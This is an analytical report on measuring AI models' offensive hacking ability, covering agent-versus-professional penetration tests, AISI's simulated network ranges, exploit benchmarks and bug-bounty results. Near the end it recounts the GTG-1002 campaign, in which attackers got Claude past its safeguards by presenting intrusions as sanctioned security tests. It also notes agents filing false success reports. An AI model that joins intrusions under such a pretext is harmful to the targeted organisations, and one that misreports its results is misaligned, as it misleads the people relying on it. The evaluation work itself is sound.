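The best agent's run cost $96.32. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), which compares CAI with human experts on 54 CTFs, puts the cost of human labor at €45 ($48.54) an hour. At that rate, $96.32 would pay for less than two hours of one person's work. But CAI's developers had also put in 500 hours, which would cost about $24,000 at the same rate. The development cost matters much less to someone who runs the agent on thousands of targets than to someone who wants to attack one.

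### Ten professionals on a live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared people and AI on real networks instead of in competitions. They recruited ten professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the flaws. The testers worked on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Each received $2,000 and had four days of access, during which they could work for up to ten hours. Six existing AI agents were given the same task, as was ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built in which one model directs several others at once.

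Nobody had planted flaws in the network, so there was no answer key. The researchers scored each valid finding on its severity, from 1 point (informational) to 8 (critical), and its technical complexity. For an exploited flaw, complexity was the difficulty of finding it plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the tester only confirmed that the flaw existed, the formula subtracted a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding it.

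For example, a high-severity flaw (5 points) with a detection difficulty of 4 and an exploitation difficulty of 8 is worth 17 points to someone who exploits it and 7.4 to someone who only confirms it.

| Tester | Valid findings | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
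| Third professional | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest professional | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. This result doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since ARTEMIS came second on severity and third on both complexity and the number of valid findings. The formula affects the ranking of the professionals more. The person with the highest severity score came third among the professionals overall, apparently because they confirmed many flaws without exploiting them.

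The formula doesn't deduct points for false reports, which the agents submitted more often than the professionals. Two of the 11 reports from the better version of ARTEMIS were invalid, and five of the other version's 11 were invalid or duplicates. The ten professionals submitted two such reports in total. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, which anybody looking at the screen would have noticed.

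The agents and the professionals missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals gained control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page, which ARTEMIS missed because it works by text commands. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old management server. None of the professionals did, because modern browsers would not open its outdated page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them in at least one trial. It seems to have had more trouble recognising where to look than exploiting what it found.

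Lin and colleagues say in an appendix that they designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing ARTEMIS with one of the strongest professionals. If that version took second place, its rank partly reflects what they had learned from a person attacking the same network. The test also differed from a real attack because the university's staff knew about it and let through suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. Penetration tests usually last longer, one or two weeks, and people may gain more from the extra time than agents do.

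Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version outscored only five of the ten professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over the ten hours that counted, the cheaper version cost about $30 per valid finding and the better one $66, while the ten professionals would cost $87 at $60 an hour. If each invalid report also wastes an hour of a $60-an-hour employee's time, these figures become $80, $79 and $89, which makes ARTEMIS only slightly cheaper.

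The study also offers a rare check on whether CTF scores predict performance on real networks. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the short, separate problems in *Cybench* and a simpler scaffold called CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The scaffold made a large difference on the university's network, where the job was long and had many possible targets. ARTEMIS scored 53.2 there and CyAgent scored 19.4.

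The results can't confirm AISI's labels, because Lin and colleagues recorded the professionals' certificates, the flaws they had discovered and their self-rated skill, but not their years of experience. The professionals rated their overall hacking skill from 6 to 8 out of 10. These ratings correlated with their scores at about 0.6, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a group of ten. One professional who runs a penetration-testing firm and chose a rating of 8 scored less than half as much as the best. The best of the ten scored more than four times as much as the worst, so "as good as a professional" could refer to very different levels of performance.

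### Does AI help experts more?

RAND found larger gains for novices than for technical users, and Meta found a gain for novices and a small loss for experts. A much larger comparison found the opposite pattern. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used agentic AI with 958 that didn't in NeuroGrid, a three-day contest with 36 challenges. AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many as those without it. Less-skilled teams had weaker results with AI.

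Both patterns could be real. A chatbot can narrow the gap between novices and experts by teaching novices the basics that experts already know. An agent that can attempt many problems at once helps experts more, because they are better at telling which of its ideas are worth pursuing. The RAND trial tested chatbots on a few set problems, while NeuroGrid let teams use agents on a wide range of problems.

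But the NeuroGrid teams probably chose for themselves whether to use AI, and an elite team that builds its own agents may already have been stronger. RAND avoided this problem by assigning people at random. The published measures also don't obviously agree. MSP Channel's *AI vs. human* gives a solve-rate ratio of 3.2 across all participants, more than twice the 1.4 for output. Hack The Box also sells cybersecurity training, so the finding that AI works best for skilled teams suits its business.

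Researchers could measure how much time AI saves an individual expert by having the expert do half the tasks with AI and half without, then comparing the times. People get faster with practice, though, which can distort the comparison. To address this problem in an experiment on how attackers think, IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, wrote two versions of each challenge, similar in aim but different enough that solving one didn't reveal the solution to the other. It also had two groups take the experimental and control versions in opposite orders. Researchers could use the same design to compare work with and without AI.

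### How to test the labels on people

To test a label such as "apprentice", evaluators would have to give the tasks to people whose experience they know. They would recruit from all four of AISI's levels, give everyone the same tools but no AI, and count failures as well as successes. If an apprentice label is correct, most people with one to three years' experience should solve the task, and most people with less shouldn't. The evaluators should set both predictions before the test.

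Here are some invented results for four tasks that a rater had placed at apprentice level:

| Task | Non-experts | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 10 years | 10 years or more | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 65% | 85% | 90% | The label is right |
| B | 60% | 70% | 80% | 85% | The label is too high |
| C | 0% | 10% | 55% | 80% | It is a practitioner task |
| D | 15% | 20% | 25% | 25% | Years of experience hardly matter |

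Task D is the hardest to place on the scale because it may depend on a speciality that few people learn, however long they work. If it does, no level on the scale describes it. Evaluators would need to record what kind of work people had done, as well as for how long.

Such a test would be expensive but possible. If 15 people from each of four levels attempted each of AISI's 70 comparison tasks, they would make 4,200 attempts. At an average of three hours each, that is 12,600 hours of work, or about $756,000 at $60 an hour. RAND's participants had up to eight hours each, so they could have worked at most 1,256 hours in total. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR2* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 skilled attackers had two eight-hour days each, or 320 hours in total.

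If each person attempted a random dozen of the 70 tasks, the evaluators would need 350 people, including nearly 90 with at least ten years' experience who could spare about a week. Recruiting enough of these experienced people would probably be harder than getting the funding.

Fifteen people per level are too few to tell whether a single task is labelled correctly, because a measured success rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. They would be enough to check a whole level. The 15 people with one to three years' experience would make 375 attempts at the 25 apprentice tasks, which gives a margin of roughly 5 points, or somewhat more because the same people attempt several tasks.

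The evaluators would also have to prevent the human participants from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that people in a control group may encounter AI through ordinary search engines, use chatbots after hours or share answers. It also notes that incentives can strongly affect performance. A flat fee like the one in the ARTEMIS study gives people little reason to persist with a hard task after many hours. A bonus for each solution would make a failure more likely to reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of effort.

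Open competitions may no longer show how well people perform without AI. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams solved every challenge in the company's annual business contest in 2024, three did in 2025 and 15 did in 2026. The challenges changed over those years, so the company doesn't treat the counts as a fixed measure of difficulty, but more teams using AI would be an obvious explanation for the rise. If evaluators checked a task's difficulty label against the 2026 results, the label could then reflect how hard the task is for people using AI agents.

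None of the labelled suites described so far appears to have been fully tested in this way. AISI's timings show how long experts need but not whether apprentices would fail. OpenAI relied on an in-house expert's judgement for its high-school, collegiate and professional levels, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Palisade had results from thousands of people but measured a team's expertise by its place on the leaderboard. That can't test a skill label, because it defines the best performers as experts.

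RAND's trial came closest, with people in two skill groups and a control group without AI. If AISI commissions another such trial, it could include a few dozen of its own labelled tasks and recruit some practitioners. The control group's results would then provide the missing check on the labels.

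## Simulated attacks on whole networks

Even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation. Someone who breaks into a company's network has to map it, steal login details, move from one machine to the next and deal with whatever goes wrong. A complete operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, let evaluators test whether a model can combine these skills over a long attack.

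Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces the company's own whole-attack tests, reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, follow a plan with branches or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing tasks separately underestimates the risk. Its evidence seems to suggest the opposite, because separate tests leave out the parts of an attack where models fail and so make them look more capable than they are.

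Hack The Box drew a similar contrast from its 2025 contest AI vs. Humans. It said that AI teams kept up with people on one-step problems but that people far outperformed them on multi-step ones, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The evidence is thin because the best agents missed only one of the 20 problems. Hack The Box was also launching a cyber range for AI agents when it made the claim.

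### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines spread over four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The steps include stealing login details, moving between machines and reverse engineering, and AISI groups them into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, describes the final goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database.

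Counting completed steps gives partial credit, which a CTF doesn't. A model that gets stuck after 20 steps scores higher than one that never leaves the first machine.

The model works in a simple scaffold with standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI sets when it tracks long-term trends on narrow tasks. At advertised prices, a full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs about $85, according to AISI.

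The network has no defenders or defensive software, and the scoring doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. An attack that a security team would easily notice could still get full marks.

### The estimate of 20 hours

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Its posts on the range don't present this figure as a recorded time or explain how AISI arrived at it.

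Twenty hours for 32 steps averages 37.5 minutes per step. If AISI had specialists estimate each step and added up the results, random errors would partly cancel out, but an error shared across the estimates would not. People who know the route tend to forget how long it takes to find. If a newcomer to the network lost an extra 15 minutes at every step, the total would rise from 20 hours to 28.

The figure also seems to be for an expert who finishes. Some experts might get stuck at a step outside their speciality and give up. A few timed attempts, like those AISI arranged for some of its narrow tasks, would show how long the range takes and how many people can complete it.

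### First completions

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also became the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment (operational technology).

| Model | Range | Runs finished | Average steps completed |
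|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Cooling Tower | None | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | – |

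Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Three completions in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The jump from three completions to six could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three finished runs with seven unfinished ones. The model completed about 220 steps in its ten attempts, and the finished runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6 usually got.

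These results are also lower bounds. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and expects it would have got further with more tokens. AISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody has given it access, but that the test couldn't show how it would do against a well-defended network.

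### When narrow tasks and ranges disagree

Two open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones than their scores on narrow tasks would suggest.

| Open-weight model | Closed model it matches on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gets as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Falls short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.19 |

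Each model drops by about one step in Anthropic's model line. AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, but considers this weaker evidence than the comparison on narrow tasks because it has few ranges.

A similar gap appears within a single model. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest narrow tasks, which take an expert 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. It finished the 20-hour range only six times in ten, even with 40 times as many tokens. The range's greater length probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If the risk of failure per hour of expert work were the same in both tests, a 60% chance of completing 20 hours of work would imply about an 82% chance (0.6^(8/20)) of completing eight. The model would then be expected to fail at least five of its 30 attempts at the narrow tasks (five per task), rather than none.

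An hour of chained work therefore seems harder for this model than an hour of isolated work. The evidence isn't conclusive. Six completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 88%, which would make a perfect score on the long tasks much less surprising. The range might also take experts considerably longer than 20 hours.

### Missing skill or missing persistence

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. AISI points out that results like this can't show why a model stops. It may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have the skill but lose track of its plan, repeat itself or give up.

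The difference affects whether an attacker could succeed by running the model more times. At the prices above, 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about as much as one with Opus 4.6. If V4-Pro has a 2% chance of finishing each run, 71 independent runs give it a 76% chance of finishing at least once. If it can't do one of the steps at all, every run will fail, and the attacker needs a person or a better model for that step.

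If every step carried the same risk of ending the run, a model that finishes 30% of its runs, as Mythos Preview did, would succeed at about 96.3% of steps, since 0.963³² ≈ 0.30, and its failed runs would end after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed runs averaged about 18 steps. The difference would make sense if failures clustered at a few hard steps late in the chain, which would suggest missing skills more than a steady loss of focus. But seven failed runs are too few to rule out chance.

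Evaluators could separate the two explanations by starting a model just before the step where it usually stalls, with a fresh context and a short summary of what it has found. If it then completes the step, it has the skill and probably lost track of its work during the long run. If it fails repeatedly, it probably lacks the skill. The summary would have to be brief, because a hint about where to look could remove the hardest part of the step. After receiving hints, ARTEMIS, the agent that competed with professionals on a university network, found flaws it had previously missed.

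When a model gets stuck partway through a chain, the test also can't measure the skills needed for later steps. The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the range, so the test showed hardly anything about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

### Zero Energy

Both of AISI's early ranges contained a route the designers had prepared for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) announced results for Zero Energy, a range with no such route. AISI built it over five months with the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review the design.

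Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its office, management and research departments each have a separate system of Windows accounts, so controlling one doesn't automatically give an attacker control of the others. The network is hardened, meaning its designers closed off common weaknesses and added protections. Administrators have a dedicated computer for their most sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines.

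A model starts on a computer connected to this network, without any login details. Its goal is to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research department. As in a CTF, it finishes by submitting a string that a program can check, but AISI gives it only the objective.

The results below come from AISI's report, as described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

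| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that reached the goal | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, less than the limit AISI had set for The Last Ones. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took nearly three times as long. Most headlines gave the fastest time, rounded to about five hours.

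The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. A model with a true rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so the real rate is probably higher than 78%. Even 78% would be far above any rate AISI had reported for The Last Ones, a much easier network.

AISI saw new behaviour from the models on this range. They "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. On Zero Energy, a model had to find out whether there was a weakness at all, whereas on The Last Ones it could succeed by recognising and using each prepared weakness.

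Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them.

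AISI's mistaken forecast shows that people who know a task well can badly misjudge when a model will solve it. It doesn't show that AISI misjudged how hard the network is for human experts, because the forecast was about models.

### Why an older model failed every time

GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost as good as GPT-6 Astra on isolated tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the average success rates for both:

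| Type of isolated task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Small differences like these compound over a long attack. If an attack required 20 network tasks and ten exploits, with no retries, a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rates would complete it with probability 0.94²⁰ × 0.85¹⁰, or about 6%, whereas a model that never fails at either would always complete it. Real attackers can often retry, which would raise the 6%. But Sol's 85% may mean that it always fails certain exploits, in which case any attack that required one of them would fail every time.

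Compounding may not explain the whole difference, because Irregular's challenges probably require less original research than Zero Energy did. Either way, a security team that had seen only the isolated scores would have had little reason to expect one model to fail every time and the other to succeed in every completed run.

GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evasion, or avoiding detection. A network with a security team monitoring it would be a much harder test of this skill than Zero Energy was.

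### What made the network easier

Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI investigated alerts or shut intruders out. Sperisen and colleagues had recommended after their own tests that evaluators add active defenders. A security team would have most of a day to notice a median run of 15.4 hours, and nearly two days to notice GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours.

The models also began closer to their goal than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the machines on the edge of the network, though they still had no passwords. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an intruder were already inside.

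This removes a stage of the attack, but The Last Ones also starts after the attacker has gained access, so the two ranges can still be compared. AISI's own checks missed the error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and real companies often make similar mistakes. The next version will have stronger barriers inside the network, and Mathur reports that AISI will test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. The results should show how much the mistake helped the models.

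AISI turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. This may matter a lot, since the goal was to recover an administrator's stored credential. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company that patches promptly and uses those protections would be a harder target, but it is unclear how much harder.

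The network was also unusually small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now use cloud services to manage their accounts. It had no real users to deceive and no forgotten old systems. Cloud services could make a real network harder or easier to attack, but old systems and careless users would mostly help the attacker.

The models had no internet connection and ran without the safeguards against hacking requests that OpenAI includes in the public versions. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

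AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI argued that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. The models had already succeeded in 12 out of 12 attempts, but these changes might make the attack faster and cheaper, or let the models beat a harder network. The other caveats still apply, because a model capable of more than Zero Energy required can still fail against a team that disconnects it after an hour.

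### NCSC's response

NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day. In it, deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh argued that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. He cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

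Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves, given the security practices NCSC commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. That comparison is a sensible way to use the result. The test can't show whether the models could break into a well-defended bank, but it is fairly direct evidence that they could break into a company with weaker protections than Zero Energy and nobody watching its network at night.

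Haigh also expected open-weight models to reach similar skill during 2027, because they trail the leading models by four to six months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so that lag would put the date between mid-March and mid-May. But on AISI's ranges, which are the closer comparison here, GLM-5.2 trailed by nearly seven months and DeepSeek V4-Pro by more. A seven-month lag would mean mid-June, still within Haigh's forecast. All these dates assume that open-weight developers can repeat the large gains of 2026 as quickly as they repeated earlier, smaller ones.

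NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It told them to take systems off the internet where possible, fix flaws in the rest within hours instead of days, and watch continuously for intruders. Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new.

### A human scale without a human solution

AISI at least estimated how long The Last Ones would take a human. Help Net Security's detailed account of the Zero Energy report gives the models' hours, tokens and costs, but no human completion time or skill level.

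Such a figure would be hard to produce in advance. A rater normally reads a task's solution and judges who could have found it, but AISI had no solution to show a rater when it built Zero Energy. SOLVE has the same limitation with undiscovered flaws.

NCSC's review of the design may be the closest thing to a human attempt. Diario TI, relying on another site's summary, reports that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal. If so, they missed what the models later found. But reviewing a design is quite different from spending days attacking a working network, which can reveal configuration errors that don't appear on any diagram.

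The models' own working time can't replace an estimate of how long an expert would take. GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra on the same network, so the hours depend on the model as well as the task. There is also no fixed rate for converting model hours into expert hours. GPT-5.5 once solved a reverse-engineering problem about 70 times as fast as AISI thought an expert would. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would equal 15.4 hours of expert work if the model worked at human speed, but 1,078 hours, or about 27 working weeks, if it worked 70 times as fast.

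AISI could now have experts read the transcripts of the 23 successful runs and estimate the skill they required. Hindsight would bias these estimates, because a clever idea looks easier once somebody has explained it. The experts would also be rating the routes the models chose, and a person might find a simpler route or never consider the models' routes.

Years of experience are a poor measure of how hard this kind of task is. The models drew on knowledge of network protocols, the inner workings of operating systems, and cryptography. Few people are expert in all three, so a company attempting Zero Energy would probably hire a team. AISI's scale describes one person's experience and has no level for a team of, say, four specialists with ten years each.

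OpenAI avoids the problem by defining its highest level of hacking risk, "Critical", by what a model can achieve. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers said the Zero Energy results supported the conclusion that both Astra models meet this threshold.

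This definition needs no human baseline, but it depends on what counts as hardened. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", while the same model beat AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be true if Irregular's targets had stronger protections, such as the ones AISI had to turn off, but readers can't tell that from the word "hardened" alone.

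A human baseline is still possible. AISI could correct the router's settings and invite three teams of four professionals to attack the network for four weeks. At $60 an hour, their 1,920 hours would cost about $115,000. If one team succeeded after two weeks, AISI could report a rough human time for such a team. If all three failed, AISI would know only that such teams usually need more than four weeks or can't do it at all.

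## Checks against real software and real attacks

Evaluators design their tasks and networks to be attacked, so real software and real companies are a more direct check on whether the scores reflect ability outside the test. Some of the evidence comes from benchmarks built on flaws in widely used programs, where the evaluator sees every attempt. The rest comes from reports of actual break-ins, and usually nobody sees all the attempts in those cases.

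### Known flaws in Chrome's engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model received a description, the patch that fixed it, and a copy of V8 from before the fix with its normal protections switched on. The model then had 300 turns to attack that copy, where each turn was one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

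This resembles a common kind of attack, in which attackers study a published fix to learn what was wrong and then target anyone who hasn't installed it. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that about 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report began with a software flaw, and that flaws were a more common starting point than stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years.

ExploitBench gives partial credit through 16 milestones in five stages. The model has to run the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control of memory inside a boundary that V8 enforces, extend that control beyond the boundary, and run code of its own. A program checks the milestones, for example by hiding a random number in memory and testing whether the model's exploit can read it. The exploit must pass three rounds with different numbers, so the model gets no credit for falsely claiming success.

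The table shows some of the results alongside AISI's later comparison on expert-level tasks. The ExploitBench columns show the number of flaws, out of 41, for which the model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | AISI expert-level success rate | Triggered the flaw | Limited memory control | Control beyond the boundary | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
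| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

AISI considered Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 too close to rank. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview built 18 complete exploits and GPT-5.5 built none, although GPT-5.5 built one when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's coding program. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did about equally well on V8, although they are 23 points apart on AISI's tasks.

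Safeguards may explain part of the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because AISI had access to a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests, while Lee and Brumley used the public one. The turn limit probably doesn't explain it, because the weaker models got stuck before running out of turns, with very different numbers left. The mix of tasks is a more likely explanation. AISI's expert level includes cryptography and reverse engineering, so a model that is poor at exploits can make up for it on those tasks. Someone responsible for a browser would therefore have learned little from the two models' nearly equal AISI scores.

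The result also depends on the definition of success. CyberGym, one of the benchmarks Lyptus Research used for its time horizons, counts an attempt as successful if the program crashes. By roughly that standard, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 flaws to 27, which looks like a moderate difference.

Lee and Brumley also tried nudging the models during their attempts, for instance by telling them to continue when they stopped early. This raised the number of flaws where GPT-5.5 gained limited memory control from 13 to 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8, and technical failures that ended its attempts early tripled. The middle of the ranking therefore depends on the setup, but Mythos Preview stayed at the top, since it still completed 16 exploits and no other model completed any.

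ExploitBench compares the model with humans by price instead of years of experience. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 then in use. An average attempt by Mythos Preview cost about $204, so three attempts at all 41 flaws cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because Lee and Brumley had prepared its tools and picked out the patch. The bounty also reflects what Google is willing to pay, and a researcher with the right speciality might earn it in a few days.

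### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI ran ExploitBench on newer models, with the safeguards on the American ones turned off. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's score comes entirely from partial progress on the flaws. It never got as far as running its own code, which the leading models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

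GLM-5.2 didn't complete an exploit in Lee and Brumley's test either, which fits its results on AISI's graded tasks. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on those tasks, and neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor the newer Opus 4.7 completed an exploit in Lee and Brumley's test. A security team relying on the graded tasks would have had roughly the right expectation of GLM-5.2.

The three results were also in the same order on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, though three results would match in order by chance one time in six. The gaps between the results were quite different. Kimi K3 finished the network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models finished it six or seven times. Kimi K3 is therefore a greater concern for a small company with weak security than for Google's browser team.

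V8 is a single, unusually well-protected program. *ExploitGym* (2026) covers a wider range, with 520 tasks based on ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 on V8, and others on the Linux kernel. Evaluators can switch individual protections on and off to measure how much each one reduces a model's success. This would be more useful to a company than knowing only whether a model can beat a "hardened" target.

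### Flaws nobody had found

The benchmarks above use flaws that somebody had already found. Finding a new flaw is a separate skill. Testers can't prepare an answer key for it in advance, but they can check a discovery afterwards by reproducing it or asking the software's owners to confirm it.

DARPA, a research agency of the American military, got around the problem by planting flaws and checking the results against its own list. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 of these flaws in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. The teams also reported 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which are better evidence of what the systems can do with ordinary software.

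Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay for reports of security flaws, provide another check. XBOW, an automated security-testing system, submitted nearly 1,060 reports through the bug bounty platform HackerOne and reached first place on its US leaderboard in the first half of 2025. The programmes' owners had confirmed and fixed 130 of the reported flaws, or about 12%. Some of the other reports could be duplicates or still awaiting review, so they weren't necessarily false, but the total number of reports is a poor measure of how many useful flaws a system finds.

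The largest claim is Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Anthropic has an interest in the claim, but the makers of that software can test it, and a patch for a reported flaw is fairly good evidence that the flaw was real.

Even a confirmed flaw doesn't show how much skill a human would have needed to find it. If a flaw went unnoticed for 20 years, it may have been extremely hard to find, or nobody may have looked at that part of the program. In the second case, a model that reads everything has an advantage even if it is less skilled than an expert.

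### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to Chinese state-sponsored hackers, whom Anthropic named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

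The hackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. They got the model to take part by presenting the attacks as tests that security firms were running on their clients' defences. Claude then explored networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. People approved the move from exploration to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the choice of data to take.

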